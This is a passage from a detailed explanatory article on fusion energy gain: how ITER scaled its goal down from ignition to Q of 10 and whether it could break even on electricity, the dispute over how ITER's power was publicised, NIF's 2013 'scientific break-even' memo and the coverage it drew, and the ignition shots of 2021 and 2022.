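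Reporting fusion energy as a total in megajoules avoids disputes over transient plasmas, but it omits the energy put in. At a Q of 0.33, JET's 59 megajoules of fusion energy required about 180 megajoules of heating. The machine used far more electricity than that, because its copper magnets also needed power.

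## ITER's goal: from ignition to a gain of ten

ITER, the tokamak under construction at Cadarache in southern France, grew out of summit meetings in 1985 at which government leaders called for closer cooperation on fusion. Europe, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States began designing it together in 1988, aiming for a plasma that would ignite and keep itself burning. Ten years later they concluded that they might not be able to pay for such a machine, and they settled for a design that would cost half as much and reach a Q of at least 10.

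JET's physicists had changed how they calculated gain. ITER's partners instead kept the measure and lowered the target, as they openly stated in their design reports. Confusion arose later, when ITER's website and other public sources shortened the new goal to "500 megawatts from 50". Those figures describe only the plasma. The whole plant would draw somewhere between 235 and 400 MW of electricity during a burn and would generate none, because it has no turbine.

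### The 1998 design

The partners set detailed objectives in 1992 and had a complete design by July 1998. *ITER Overview*, by Shimomura, Aymar and colleagues, quotes the central aim as "demonstrating controlled ignition and extended burn", with steady operation as an ultimate goal. The burn would last about 1,000 seconds. At the nominal fusion power of 1,500 MW, alpha particles would supply 300 MW of heating. For ignition, this heating had to cover all the plasma's energy losses.

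Nobody could be sure that the plasma in the 1998 design would ignite. The designers had to extrapolate from much smaller tokamaks to estimate how well it would hold its heat, and their margin for ignition was only about as large as the uncertainty in that estimate. They therefore provided 100 MW of outside heating, which could also sustain a burn at a Q of 10 or more if the plasma fell short of ignition. ITER later adopted this fallback, a Q of 10, as its goal.

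### Half the cost

ITER's goal changed because of cost. Europhysics News reported in June 1998 that the partners considered the design technically sound and likely to achieve its mission, but too expensive to build. Shimomura and colleagues wrote that the partners were seeking savings "at the expense of assured performance". A working group drew up less demanding objectives, and the ITER Council, the project's governing body, asked for a machine with about half the original capital cost.

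The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Summary of the ITER Final Design Report* (2001) requires a Q of at least 10, "not precluding ignition".

| | 1998 design | 2001 design |
|---|---|---|
| Goal for the plasma | Controlled ignition, burning for about 1,000 s | Q of at least 10, burning for 300 to 500 s |
| Fusion power | 1,500 MW | 500 MW |
| Radius of the ring | 8.1 m | 6.2 m |
| Plasma volume | about 2,000 m³ | 837 m³ |
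| Plasma current | 21 million amperes | 15 million amperes |
| Outside heating installed | 100 MW | 73 MW |
| Capital cost, in 1989 dollars | 5.6 billion | 2.8 billion |

The 1998 volume is calculated from the plasma's dimensions. The partners also halved the required intensity of neutrons on the wall, from about 1 MW per square metre to 0.5, so the smaller machine would test materials and components less severely.

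The working group also considered replacing ITER with several cheaper experiments, each devoted to one problem. It decided against this because the problems interact. Alpha heating changes the pressure inside the plasma, which changes how well the plasma holds its heat, which in turn changes the alpha heating, and all of this has to work with the system that removes heat and helium ash. Physicists could study the combination only in a machine where alpha particles provide most of the heating for a long time. The United States left the project in 1999 under pressure from Congress and rejoined in 2003.

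The ITER Council's *Final Report of the ITER Engineering Design Activities* still states that ITER would achieve its overall objective by demonstrating controlled ignition. A few paragraphs later, its list of technical objectives requires only that "controlled ignition should not be precluded". The partners maintained that the smaller machine met the same overall objective. That is fair if the objective is to demonstrate the "scientific and technological feasibility" of fusion power, which is broad enough to cover either design, but it is not true if the objective includes demonstrating controlled ignition.

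The lower goal is still useful for a power plant. Alpha particles supply two thirds of the heating at a Q of 10, not much less than the four fifths they supply at a Q of about 20, which a practical magnetic plant would need.

### What a gain of ten would show

The outline design presented to the partners in ITER (2000) gives the power balance of a typical plasma. Fusion releases 410 MW. Neutrons carry away about 328 MW of this, and alpha particles leave the other 82 MW in the plasma. External heating adds 40 MW and the plasma's own current about 1 MW. In total the plasma receives 123 MW, two thirds of it from alpha particles. It loses the same amount, 48 MW as radiation and 75 MW as heat and particles crossing its edge.

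At a gain of ten, ITER's plasma would be a burning plasma, heated mostly by alpha particles from its own fusion reactions. No tokamak has produced one. In JET's record pulse, at a Q of 0.62, alphas supplied only about a tenth of the heating. When alphas supply most of the heating, a small change in how well the plasma is insulated has a large effect on the gain.

Q depends strongly on how well the plasma holds its heat. If the plasma held its heat 20% better than expected, it would need about 103 MW instead of 123 to stay at the same temperature. The alphas would still provide 82 MW, so the outside heating could drop to about 20 MW and Q would double to 20. If the losses were 20% higher than expected, the outside heating would have to rise to about 66 MW, and Q would be only about 6.

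The same sensitivity means that ITER might approach ignition, the possibility left open by the phrase "not precluding ignition". ITER's designers calculated that Q could reach 50 if insulation were 20% better than expected and the density and heating were adjusted to suit. Alphas would then supply 91% of the heating. The designers treated a Q of 50 as "representative of" controlled ignition, though it is not actual ignition. A 20% improvement is optimistic but not unreasonable, since the formula they used to predict the insulation has a typical error of about 15% when applied to existing tokamaks.

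The designers also estimated the chance of reaching a Q of 10 and called it high. With the plasma current raised to about 17 million amperes, they put the probability at about 90% under the more pessimistic of two assumptions about the error. Raising the current that far shortens the pulse and makes a sudden loss of the plasma more likely. The designers warned that the estimate came from a model and covered only one source of uncertainty.

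The length of the burn matters as much as Q. JET's best tritium plasma sustained its performance for about half a confinement time. ITER's plasma would burn for 400 seconds, more than a hundred times its confinement time of 3.7 seconds. Warming it up would take about 350 megajoules, compared with about 16,000 megajoules of outside heating over the whole burn. Subtracting the warm-up energy would change Q by about 2%, so the 1990s dispute over that adjustment would hardly matter.

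The 2001 objectives also include a gain figure for continuous operation, which attracts less attention. A tokamak normally drives its plasma current with a transformer, which can sustain the current only for a limited time. To run continuously, ITER would have to use beams and waves instead, and these take a lot of power. For this mode the partners asked the project only to "aim at" a Q of 5, the threshold of a burning plasma. In 2000 the designers had not yet worked out a complete scenario that would achieve it.

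### The plant's electricity account

The 50 MW in "500 MW from 50 MW" is the heating power that reaches the plasma. The beams and radio-wave generators that supply it draw more than twice that much electricity. *Appendix A — ITER Power Values* (Krivit, 2018) reproduces an estimate that they are about 40% efficient, so they would need 125 MW. The physicist Wallace Manheimer assumed 150 MW in a 2020 letter to Physics Today.

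The rest of the plant also needs power. ITER's magnets are superconducting, so they carry current without resistance, but refrigerators have to keep them a few degrees above absolute zero. Pumps have to move cooling water through the machine. ITER's *Power supply* page lists a requirement of 110 MW for the plant and its buildings, about 80% of it for cooling water and refrigeration. During plasma operation, the total can rise to 620 MW for periods of 30 seconds. Steven Krivit, a science writer who publishes the website New Energy Times, gives a higher figure, at least 150 MW, for the plant's systems apart from heating.

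ITER's output will be 500 MW of fusion heat plus the 50 MW of heating power, which comes back out of the plasma. ITER will discard all of this heat through its cooling system. A turbine with the 40% efficiency of a good steam plant would make 220 MW of electricity from the 550 MW. Manheimer counted only the fusion heat, at an efficiency of one third, and got about 170 MW.

| Electricity during the burn, in MW | Favourable assumptions | Unfavourable assumptions |
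|---|---|---|
| Drawn by the heating systems | 125 | 150 |
| Drawn by cooling, refrigeration and other systems | 110 | 150 |
| Total drawn | 235 | 300 |
| What a turbine could have made | 220 | 170 |
| Net | −15 | −130 |

ITER has published a higher estimate of its own power demand. *Feeding the beast*, an article about the site's power lines, estimates that ITER will need on average three to four times as much power as Tore Supra, a French tokamak that needs up to 100 MW for each shot. If ITER drew 400 MW and generated 170 MW, the shortfall would be 230 MW. Taken together, these figures suggest that an ITER with a turbine would at best roughly cover its own needs while the plasma burned, and would more likely fall short by about 100 MW.

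At a Q of 10, ITER would not break even on electricity, although the usual formula puts engineering breakeven for a magnetic plant at a Q of about 2.6. This is partly because ITER's heating systems are less efficient than the 70% assumed in that figure. Even so, its heat could make 220 MW of electricity, more than the 125 MW that the heating systems draw. The refrigerators and pumps, which the formula leaves out, would use up the surplus.

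Two features of the machine make the real balance worse. ITER can start a 400-second burn only once every 1,800 seconds, while the refrigerators and pumps keep running at about 100 MW in between. Over a full cycle, a turbine could return less than 40% of the electricity the plant consumed, even on the favourable assumptions. The cooling water is also too cold, at about 120°C according to the IAEA summary, for any engine to convert more than about 23% of the heat. These are sensible choices for an experiment, but producing the 200 MW or so of electricity cited in many accounts would require a plant with hotter cooling water.

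During the burn, ITER would produce 500 MW of fusion power and draw 235 to 400 MW of electricity. Its wall-plug gain would therefore be between 1.25 and 2.1, which would take it past fusion's "Kitty Hawk moment".

### Krivit's campaign

In January 2017, Krivit began publishing reports on how ITER described its power. Krivit (2017) argued in *The ITER Power Amplification Myth* that the project's supporters had led the public to expect the machine to produce a large surplus of power. His evidence came mostly from the project's own publicity.

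His best example is a statement from ITER's website, which Krivit (2019) quoted in a letter to Miguel Arias Cañete, then the European commissioner for energy. According to the website, the goal was "a net gain of energy", and ITER would produce "500 MW of output power for 50 MW of input power". Anyone who did not know that Q refers to the plasma would have taken these as figures for the whole machine. An older version was worse. In a passage copied by Rezwan, a contributor to a fusion forum, it gave ITER's scientific goal as "to deliver ten times the power it consumes", which is false because ITER would consume several times 50 MW.

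Other organisations repeated the error. In the same letter, Krivit criticised Europe's roadmap for fusion research, which applied the power figures to the whole device. He had spoken to several of its authors, including the lead author, and all told him they had meant the figures to apply to the plasma.

The problem also predates the smaller ITER. New Energy Times' *News Publications (Chronological)*, a collection of press statements, includes a December 1996 New York Times article on the original design. According to the article, the reactor would ignite and produce up to 1.5 billion watts of power. The quoted passage does not mention that this power was heat, or how much power the plant would consume.

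Krivit (2017) reported in November that ITER had corrected most of the statements on its website that autumn without announcing the changes. The next month, ITER's *World's Most Complex Machine is 50 Percent Completed* (2017), a press release, described the output as "500 megawatts of thermal power" and omitted both the 50 MW figure and the factor of ten. But it also called ITER a project to prove that fusion power "can be produced on a commercial scale", which ITER cannot prove because it will not generate electricity.

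The new wording still left out the electricity the plant would consume. When assembly of the tokamak began in 2020, SciTechDaily published ITER's explanation that the tokamak's heat "would translate to about 200 megawatts of electric power", enough for about 200,000 homes, if the plant ran continuously and were connected to the grid. The conversion is reasonable, but the plant would need all of that electricity itself, leaving none for homes.

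In November 2021, Krivit (2021) reported in *ITER Organization Concedes Reactor Is Not Designed for Net Power Production* that ITER had confirmed in a French publication that the reactor was not designed to produce net power. On the same day, he accused ITER's director-general, Bernard Bigot, of making a false claim about power to the French Senate. ITER now accurately describes its goal as 500 MW of fusion power "in its plasma" from 50 MW of "heating input power".

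Defenders of the project reply that Q has always been a plasma measure. *Public Communications by Fusion Representatives*, by Krivit, quotes the director of Europe's ITER agency describing the gain as "linked only to the plasma". The design reports support this. They define Q as fusion power divided by the auxiliary power injected into the plasma. The 2001 summary also lists a peak supply of 500 MW from the grid for pulses, on top of the steady load, and a budget of about 29 million dollars a year, at 1989 prices, for electricity. Anyone who read these documents could see that ITER was an experiment and not a power station.

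That answers the charge that ITER's designers hid its electricity consumption, but not the complaint about the website, whose readers had no reason to consult a design report. The error misled at least one expert. Manheimer, himself a critic of ITER, calculated that it would leave about 20 MW, "virtually nothing for the power grid". In *ITER's net loss*, published in Physics Today, Krivit (2023) pointed out that Manheimer had counted the electricity for heating but forgotten the rest of the plant.

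Krivit's own claims also need care. In 2017 he called ITER a hoax and wrote that its managers had promised 500 MW of net power. The website passages he quoted are misleading, but they contain no such promise, and they are weak evidence of deliberate deceit because the true figures were in print. *ITER True and False* (Krivit, 2018), a list of wordings, classes "500 MW of fusion power" as false or misleading. Physicists correctly use that phrase for the power released by fusion reactions, although a layman might understandably take it to mean electricity.

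The same list gives "about zero net power" as the accurate description. Five years later, in a letter to Physics Today, he put the loss at 80 MW "at best", which fits a turbine efficiency of 40%, about 130 MW for heating and 150 MW for the rest of the plant. Both figures are within the range in the table above, and they differ because they rest on different assumptions about a power plant that nobody intends to build. He was right on his main point, that for years the public description of ITER left out most of the electricity it would use.

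### The schedule since 2024

ITER has not yet made a plasma. Assembly stalled while engineers repaired cracked cooling pipes and misshapen joints in the vacuum vessel. In 2024 the project adopted a new plan that moved the start of deuterium-tritium operation from 2035 to 2039 (ITER, 2024).

The earlier stages changed more. The previous plan scheduled a "First Plasma" for 2025, a brief test that Pietro Barabaschi, who now heads ITER, describes in *The ITER Project* (2024) as having minimal scientific value. He replaced it with 27 months of research on a more complete machine, starting in 2034. Fusion experiments with deuterium alone are scheduled for 2035, and the magnets should reach full energy in 2036, three years later than under the previous plan.

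World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* reports ITER's view that its old and new schedules are not directly comparable. This is fair for the first plasmas, since the old plan called for a current of 100,000 amperes and the new one calls for 15 million. But the schedules can be compared on deuterium-tritium operation, which ITER needs for its main goal and which will start four years later under the new plan.

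In *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*, Barabaschi (2025) still gives ITER's goal as an extended burn with a Q of at least 10, and reports that work in 2024 and 2025 kept to the new schedule. Yoon, Loarte and colleagues (2025) describe a research plan with a first research phase and then two phases with tritium. ITER expects to reach a Q of 10 at 500 MW, for at least 300 seconds, in the first tritium phase. ITER also still aims for continuous operation, and Kim (2024) sets out plans for it in *The new ITER Baseline research plan and long-pulse/steady-state operations in ITER*. ITER's website no longer lists ignition among the project's aims.

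Two design changes affect how ITER will pursue this goal. Its inner wall will be tungsten instead of beryllium, and in the first phase the tungsten panels will have no water cooling, so that a plasma that goes out of control cannot cause a leak. ITER will also have more external heating, at least 103 MW in the first tritium phase compared with 73 MW in the 2001 design. With 103 MW of heating and 500 MW of fusion power, Q would be just under 5, so to reach 10 the operators will have to halve the heating and rely on the alpha particles to keep the plasma hot.

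## The National Ignition Facility's goal and the 2013 claim of breakeven

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), the largest machine in the American laser programme, is a 192-beam laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The US government built it mainly to study the physics of nuclear weapons without testing them. ITER's partners dropped ignition from their goal, but NIF's main scientific goal was to ignite a pellet of fusion fuel.

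Long before NIF existed, laser fusion researchers had settled on defining breakeven as the point at which the fusion energy equals the laser energy. In September 2013, a NIF shot released less than a hundredth of the laser energy, but the head of the laser programme told colleagues that it had reached "scientific break-even". He had compared the fusion energy with the roughly 11 kilojoules that reached the fuel, instead of the 1.8 megajoules that the laser delivered.

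### Fusion energy divided by laser energy

John Nuckolls and his colleagues at Livermore first described laser implosions in Nature in 1972. In a companion paper, *Laser Implosion of DT to Densities > 1000 g/cm³* (Nuckolls, Wood and colleagues, 1972), they calculated gain as fusion energy divided by laser energy. They thought less than a kilojoule of light might be enough to release an equal amount of fusion energy. They wrote that a plant with a 10% efficient laser and 40% efficient turbines would need a gain of 25 to generate net electricity. Wurzel and Hsu's formula gives 24 for the same efficiencies. From the start, therefore, laser fusion had separate thresholds for breakeven and useful power.

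Over the next two decades the definition of breakeven stayed the same, but estimates of the laser energy needed to reach it rose greatly. In *Laser Fusion Experiments, Facilities and Diagnostics at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory*, Ahlstrom (1980) expected that "ignition and scientific breakeven" would require Nova, a planned laser of about 300 kilojoules. A chart in the 1981 version of his paper marks scientific breakeven at a target gain of one. Livermore built Nova with half the planned beams, and it typically delivered up to 40 kilojoules of ultraviolet light, far too little for ignition. NIF's design energy of 1.8 megajoules was more than 1,800 times the 1972 estimate.

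### Two reviews and two meanings of ignition

Ignition was harder to define than breakeven. In its *Second Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1990), the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, described ignition as a physical event: the hot spot at a target's centre becomes hot and dense enough for fusion to heat it further and set the surrounding fuel burning. The council treated gain as a separate quantity. It recommended aiming for "ignition and modest gain", meaning a target gain of 2 to 10, and thought a laser costing less than 400 million dollars could probably achieve this by the end of the decade.

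By 1997 NIF's price had reached $1.15 billion, and a new committee had to judge whether the facility was ready to build. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997) acknowledges that researchers did not agree on what ignition meant. For the report, the committee adopted an "operative definition" of ignition as a gain greater than one. A footnote in the executive summary defines the input as all the laser energy that strikes the target, including the hohlraum, the metal can around the capsule. The sentence with the footnote still describes ignition in the older, physical sense, in which the first fusion reactions cause more before the fuel flies apart.

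The committee based its choice on a graph from Livermore, which showed the predicted fusion energy from NIF's planned target at different laser energies. Over a small range of laser energy, the prediction rose from almost nothing to its full value, a gain of about 6. The committee called this curve "cliff-like" and expected a similar shape if the evenness of the beams or the smoothness of the capsule varied instead. With such a steep curve, the exact threshold for ignition hardly matters, because a target's gain would be far below one if it failed to ignite and well above one if it ignited.

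The 1997 review also identified two earlier stages that instruments could detect. At a gain of about 0.1, alpha particles deposit enough energy to double the temperature at the centre of the fuel. At about 0.3, the fusing region is large enough for the burn to spread into the colder fuel outside. For a 1.8-megajoule pulse, these gains correspond to about 180 and 540 kilojoules of fusion energy. The second stage is essentially what the 1990 reviewers had called ignition, so the new definition required about three times as much energy as the old one.

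Livermore's scientists continued to use a physical definition. *The Development of Indirect Drive ICF and the Countdown to Ignition Experiments* (Lindl, 2007), a prize lecture by the chief scientist of the NIF directorate, defined ignition as the point at which heating by alpha particles sustains the burn without further energy input. Lindl noted that a target meeting the committee's definition would be well past this point. The implosion delivers about 15 kilojoules to the fuel, and at a yield of one megajoule the alpha particles add another 200 kilojoules, or 13 times as much. In ITER at a Q of 10, they would supply only twice as much heating as the external systems. A gain of one therefore implies much more self-heating in a laser target than a gain of ten does in a tokamak.

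The simulations in Lindl's lecture also showed a cliff in yield. Livermore ran 360 simulations of one target design with realistic imperfections. About two thirds yielded more than 12 megajoules and about 85% more than one, so fewer than one in five yielded between one and 12. The committee had been more cautious, calling ignition at NIF "likely, but not guaranteed".

Real targets stayed below the steep rise in yield near ignition. NIF's managers had aimed to demonstrate net energy by 30 September 2012 but missed by a wide margin, and the best yields were only about 3 kilojoules until August 2013. Years later, NIF reached the steep rise, where whether a shot counts as ignition depends on the threshold chosen. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *At the Threshold of Ignition* (2022) reports that a shot in August 2021 released about 70% of the energy needed for ignition under the committee's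 definition.

### The memo and the headlines

Early on 28 September 2013, NIF fired 1.8 megajoules of ultraviolet light at a target containing about 0.2 milligrams of fuel. The target emitted about 5 × 10¹⁵ neutrons. At 17.6 MeV per reaction, that is about 14 kilojoules of fusion energy, 75% more than any earlier shot had produced.

The next day Edward Moses, who had been running NIF, wrote in a memo to collaborating laboratories that the target's fusion energy had exceeded the input energy of the imploding fuel, and that "this is called scientific break-even" (quoted in Kramer, 2013, *A muted milestone for the National Ignition Facility*).

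Livermore made no public announcement because the federal government had shut down, and the agency in charge of the weapons laboratories had told their officials not to communicate externally. A local newspaper, the Independent, reported the result first. The BBC picked it up on 7 October, and the story then spread around the world.

BBC News' *Nuclear fusion milestone passed at US lab* reported that the fusion energy had exceeded the energy absorbed by the fuel, for the first time at any fusion facility. It called this "a step short" of ignition, because inefficiencies meant that not all of the laser's energy reached the fuel. These statements were accurate, but readers could not have guessed that less than 1% of the laser energy reached the fuel, or that ignition was still a factor of more than 100 away.

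Many other outlets dropped the words "absorbed by the fuel". Physics Today's *Confusion plagues fusion news from the National Ignition Facility in California* (2013) surveyed the coverage. Engineering.com ran the headline "Fusion reaction produces net energy", and Petroleum News reported that the reaction had generated more energy than it took to cause it. Fox News got the ratio wrong but corrected it later in the same article. NBC, the Telegraph and Ars Technica reported the result correctly. FuseNet (2013), a European fusion education network, collected more headlines, including one from the website Geek about a reactor that "produces more energy than it uses".

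On 10 October, the journal Science published a correction by its deputy news editor, *Fusion "Breakthrough" at NIF?* (Clery, 2013). Clery divided the 14 kilojoules of fusion energy by the laser pulse's 1.8 megajoules and got a gain of 0.0077. He wrote that if the pulse were a two-tonne truck travelling at 160 kilometres per hour, the fusion energy would move the same truck at about 14 kilometres per hour. Michael Campbell, a former director of NIF, told him that the experiment was good science but that he worried about "overhyping each step" on a long road.

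The most detailed criticism was *Scientific Breakeven for Fusion Energy*, an unsigned note on a website of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. It put NIF's best gain so far at 0.0078, a factor of about 125 below breakeven. It traced the usual definition through Nuckolls's 1972 paper, a 1974 review article, Ahlstrom's 1981 chart and a National Academy of Sciences report from earlier in 2013. All of them compared the fusion energy with the energy delivered to the target. The note also quoted a 2007 report in which Moses himself had tied "scientific breakeven" to getting more energy out than the laser pulse put in.

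Clery blamed the confusion partly on the shutdown, since press officers would normally have corrected reporters. They might have prevented some of the worst headlines, but the misleading term, "scientific break-even", came from Moses. He had used it in a memo to other fusion laboratories, in a sense that contradicted his own earlier usage. He stated which two energies he was comparing, so specialists could see what had happened, but the phrase was the one most likely to mislead anyone who heard about the memo second-hand.

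### From the laser to the fuel

The same 14.4 kilojoules of fusion energy give very different gains depending on where the input is measured. The first row of the table uses FuseNet's figure for the energy supplied to the laser. The capsule and fuel figures come from the paper on the shot, *Fuel gain exceeding unity in an inertially confined fusion implosion* (Hurricane, Callahan and colleagues, 2014).

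| Where the input is measured | Energy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied to the laser | 422 MJ | 0.00003 |
| Laser light delivered to the target | 1.8 MJ | 0.008 |
| Absorbed by the capsule | about 150 kJ | 0.1 |
| Delivered to all of the fuel | 10.2 to 12.0 kJ | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Delivered to the hot spot alone | 4 to 5 kJ | about 3 |

Most of the laser energy that enters the hohlraum ends up heating its gold walls, and only about a twelfth reaches the capsule as X-rays. The fuel gets about 7% of what the capsule absorbs, in line with Nuckolls and colleagues' 1972 estimate that material blasting off the pellet would carry away 90 to 95% of the energy.

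Accounts published at the time gave figures from 4 to 12 kilojoules for the energy that reached the fuel. They differed mainly because some counted only the hot spot. Betti and McCrory (2013) explain in *The significance of the latest NIF results* that the fuel received about 10 kilojoules in total. About half went into the hot spot, where the fusion took place, and half into the cold, dense fuel around it. Kramer's figure of 4 kilojoules reaching "the plasma" therefore covers only the hot spot, and the 12 kilojoules that NIF gave FuseNet by email covers all of the fuel.

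The rest of the spread comes from the method. Detectors count the neutrons, which gives the fusion energy fairly directly, but physicists have to infer the energy in the fuel. Hurricane and colleagues started with the neutron count, the temperature, the size of the hot spot and the duration of the burn, which was about 160 trillionths of a second. The fusion rate depends on the square of the density, so they could use these measurements to calculate the hot spot's density, and then its pressure and energy. They estimated the cold fuel's energy by assuming it was at the same pressure as the hot spot. They then added an allowance for energy that had escaped as X-rays and subtracted one for heating by alpha particles, because the implosion had not supplied that energy.

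As a check, they estimated from an earlier experiment that the fuel had been moving inward at about 311 kilometres per second, which gives it a kinetic energy of 9.0 ± 0.9 kilojoules. This is somewhat lower than their main estimate, as expected, because it leaves out the heat already in the fuel and the extra work done on it as it slowed down.

The BBC was right that the September shot was the first to pass the milestone it reported. Laser Focus World (2014), a trade magazine, reports that the yield of an earlier shot, on 13 August, fell just short of the energy delivered to the fuel as a whole. FuseNet objected that the August shot had already passed the milestone, because it released 8 kilojoules after its fuel absorbed about 5, but this again confuses the hot spot with the fuel. In Livermore's press release about the August shot, *Laser fusion experiment yields record energy* (2013), Moses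 claimed only that the yield exceeded the energy that the implosion deposited "in the hot spot".

The corrections also contained mistakes. Clery wrote that the yield had exceeded the X-ray energy absorbed to implode the capsule, but that energy was about ten times the yield. Kramer described 4 kilojoules as roughly 1% of the laser energy, but it is about 0.2%. He also reported that alpha particles had given the plasma nearly twice as much energy as the laser had. Clery, who had seen the same memo, reported that alpha heating had doubled the yield, which fits the later analysis much better.

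It would have mattered little whether Moses used fuel gain or scientific gain in a tokamak, where the plasma absorbs nearly all of the heating. In the September shot, only about 0.6% of the laser energy reached the fuel. Fuel gain was therefore about 160 times the target gain, and NIF would have needed a fuel gain of about 160 to break even. The adjusted gain of JET's 1991 deuterium pulse, the subject of Meade's complaint, had to reach only 1.67 for breakeven.

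This also explains how the BBC could correctly report a world first for a machine with such a low gain. JET's record 1997 pulse had a scientific gain (Q) of 0.62. If its plasma absorbed 90% of the heating, as Wurzel and Hsu assume for a typical magnetic plant, its fuel gain was about 0.7, still below one. NIF's fuel gain was higher, even though JET's scientific gain was nearly 80 times NIF's.

NIF fell short mainly because the fuel failed to burn, although the BBC's explanation gives the impression that the main reason was the energy lost between the laser and the fuel. NIF's designers had planned for those losses. In one of the designs that Lindl presented in 2007, 1.3 megajoules of laser light put 203 kilojoules into the capsule and 16 kilojoules into the fuel, and the target then released 19.9 megajoules. That is a target gain of 15, a capsule gain of 98 and a fuel gain of more than 1,200.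 In September 2013 the fuel received about two thirds as much energy as in that design, but it released about 1,400 times less.

### "Fuel gain exceeding unity"

Hurricane and colleagues published their analysis in Nature in February 2014. It covered the September shot, with a fuel gain of 1.2 to 1.4, and a shot on 19 November that released 17.3 kilojoules, with a fuel gain of 1.8 to 2.0. Two other models of the September shot gave fuel gains between 1.04 and 1.44. These estimates also support the claim that the gain exceeded one, though the lowest does so only narrowly.

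Their paper is much clearer than the memo. They state that the fusion energy exceeded only the energy deposited in the fuel. They distinguish this from exceeding the energy absorbed by the capsule or delivered by the laser, and give both figures. The two shots also show why fuel gain is a delicate measure of progress. From September to November, the yield rose by 20%, but the fuel gain rose by nearly half because the estimated energy in the fuel fell from about 11 kilojoules to 9, even though the laser pulse was slightly larger. Target gain rose only from 0.008 to 0.009.

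The improvement came from a change in the shape of the laser pulse. In NIF's first ignition campaign, small ripples on the capsule's surface grew as it imploded, and plastic from the shell probably mixed into the hot spot and cooled it. The new "high-foot" pulse delivered more power at the start. The stronger first shock made the outside of the capsule less prone to ripples, and yields rose about tenfold over the earlier campaign. But the shock also heated the fuel, which made it harder to compress.

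For specialists, the most important result was the self-heating, because ignition depends on a feedback loop in which alpha particles heat the fuel, the hotter fuel fuses faster, and the faster reactions produce more alpha particles. A fuel gain slightly above one is not a physical threshold, and a good enough implosion could reach it with little alpha heating. In NIF's earlier shots, nearly all of the yield had come from compression alone. In September, alpha particles deposited 2.0 to 2.4 kilojoules in the hot spot, more than half as much energy as it contained. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Annual Report FY2013* estimates that alpha heating increased the yield by nearly 80%, which agrees with Betti and McCrory's estimate that it caused about half of the reactions.

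Betti and McCrory compare the hot spot to the spark in a petrol engine. In the September shot, the spark grew noticeably stronger by itself for the first time, but it died before setting the rest of the fuel alight. Reaching the first of the two stages marked in 1997, a gain of 0.1, would have required about 12 times the September yield. Betti told Kramer that ignition would take around 2.5 times more pressure.

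It was also unclear whether the high-foot pulse could reach that goal. Hurricane and colleagues wrote that they could not use the laser's full power because the behaviour of the hohlraum would spoil the shape of the implosion. Paul Springer, a member of the team, told Physics World that a later shot yielded about 26 kilojoules, most of it from alpha heating. This was strong evidence that the feedback was growing, but the yield was still only about one-seventieth of the laser energy.

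Laser Focus World noted that newspapers again hailed a "fusion breakthrough". This time Livermore's press office was open, and it issued a release, *Fusion energy* (2014), that correctly described the result as a fuel gain. But the release defined ignition as releasing at least as much fusion energy as the energy "used to confine the fuel". A reader could easily take that to mean the energy delivered to the fuel, in which case NIF had already achieved ignition. The 1997 committee had avoided this ambiguity by specifying laser energy in its definition.

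Livermore's scientists later went back to the original meaning of breakeven. In December 2022 a NIF shot released more energy than the laser had delivered. Abu-Shawareb, Acree and colleagues described the shot in *Achievement of target gain larger than unity in an inertial fusion experiment* as the first laboratory demonstration of exceeding "scientific breakeven".

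## Ignition declared twice: the laser shots of August 2021 and December 2022

On 8 August 2021, a NIF shot released 1.37 megajoules of fusion energy, eight times the facility's previous record, from 1.92 megajoules of laser light. A year later, Livermore's scientists declared that the fuel had ignited in the physical sense, although the target gain was only 0.72. On 5 December 2022, another shot released 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of light. The US government announced ignition again, this time by the 1997 definition, which requires a target gain above one.

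Each claim was correct by its own definition. But the laser drew at least 300 megajoules of electricity for each shot, so the fusion energy was about 0.5% of that in August 2021 and about 1% in December 2022. The best shot since then, in April 2025, had a target gain of 4.13, but its fusion energy was less than 3% of the electricity the laser drew.

### The August 2021 shot

NIF's scientists had already produced a burning plasma in early 2021. The better of two shots that February and March released 170 kilojoules of fusion energy, just under a tenth of the laser energy, and its alpha particles heated the fuel more than the implosion did.

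For the August 2021 shot, the team changed how the energy reached the capsule. A hohlraum loses much of its radiation through the holes where the laser beams enter. *The Future of Ignition*, a 2025 article in Livermore's magazine S&TR, describes how the team narrowed these holes from 3.64 to 3.1 millimetres. This made the hohlraum about 15% more efficient, so the laser could run at lower peak power and fire for longer. In the earlier shots, the laser had switched off more than a nanosecond before the fuel reached full compression, and the shell had coasted inward with little driving it. The longer pulse cut the coasting time to 0.83 nanoseconds and squeezed the fuel harder at the end.

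The capsule also had far fewer defects, and the glass tube for filling it with fuel was 2 micrometres wide instead of 5. Defects and fill tubes both cause shell material to squirt into the hot spot, where it radiates energy away.

*Lawson Criterion for Ignition Exceeded in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb et al., 2022) reports that the result of the August 2021 shot was more than twice what the team had expected.

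| | February 2021 | August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Laser energy | 1.93 MJ | 1.92 MJ |
| Hot-spot temperature | 5.7 keV | 10.9 keV |
| Hot-spot pressure, in billions of atmospheres | about 350 | about 570 |
| Heat in the hot spot | 17 kJ | 55 kJ |
| Fusion energy | 0.17 MJ | 1.37 MJ |
| Fuel gain | 7.5 | 76 |
| Capsule gain | 0.75 | 5.8 |
| Target gain | 0.09 | 0.72 |

Judging by these fuel gains, the implosion gave the fuel about 18 kilojoules of energy in August, down from 23 in February. The extra yield therefore came from using the energy better and from the fuel heating itself. The alpha particles carried 274 kilojoules, about 15 times what the implosion had supplied. The August shot was the first in laser fusion with a capsule gain above one. It burned 1.9% of its fuel, while no earlier implosion had burned more than 0.3%.

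### Nine tests of self-heating

Ignition in the self-heating sense depends on a balance of powers in the hot spot. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues write it as an equation, which in words is

rate of heating = alpha heating − X-ray losses − heat conduction − work done by expansion

The last term changes sign during a shot. While the shell squeezes the hot spot, the work is negative and heats the plasma. Once the hot spot starts to push the shell outward, the work is positive and cools the plasma. In a simulation of the August shot, expansion was already removing about as much power as the X-rays before alpha heating peaked. A hot spot can therefore gain more energy from alpha particles than it loses through X-rays and conduction, and still fail to ignite because it expands too soon. Ignition requires alpha heating to dominate for long enough to make the temperature run away, which takes some tens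 of trillionths of a second.

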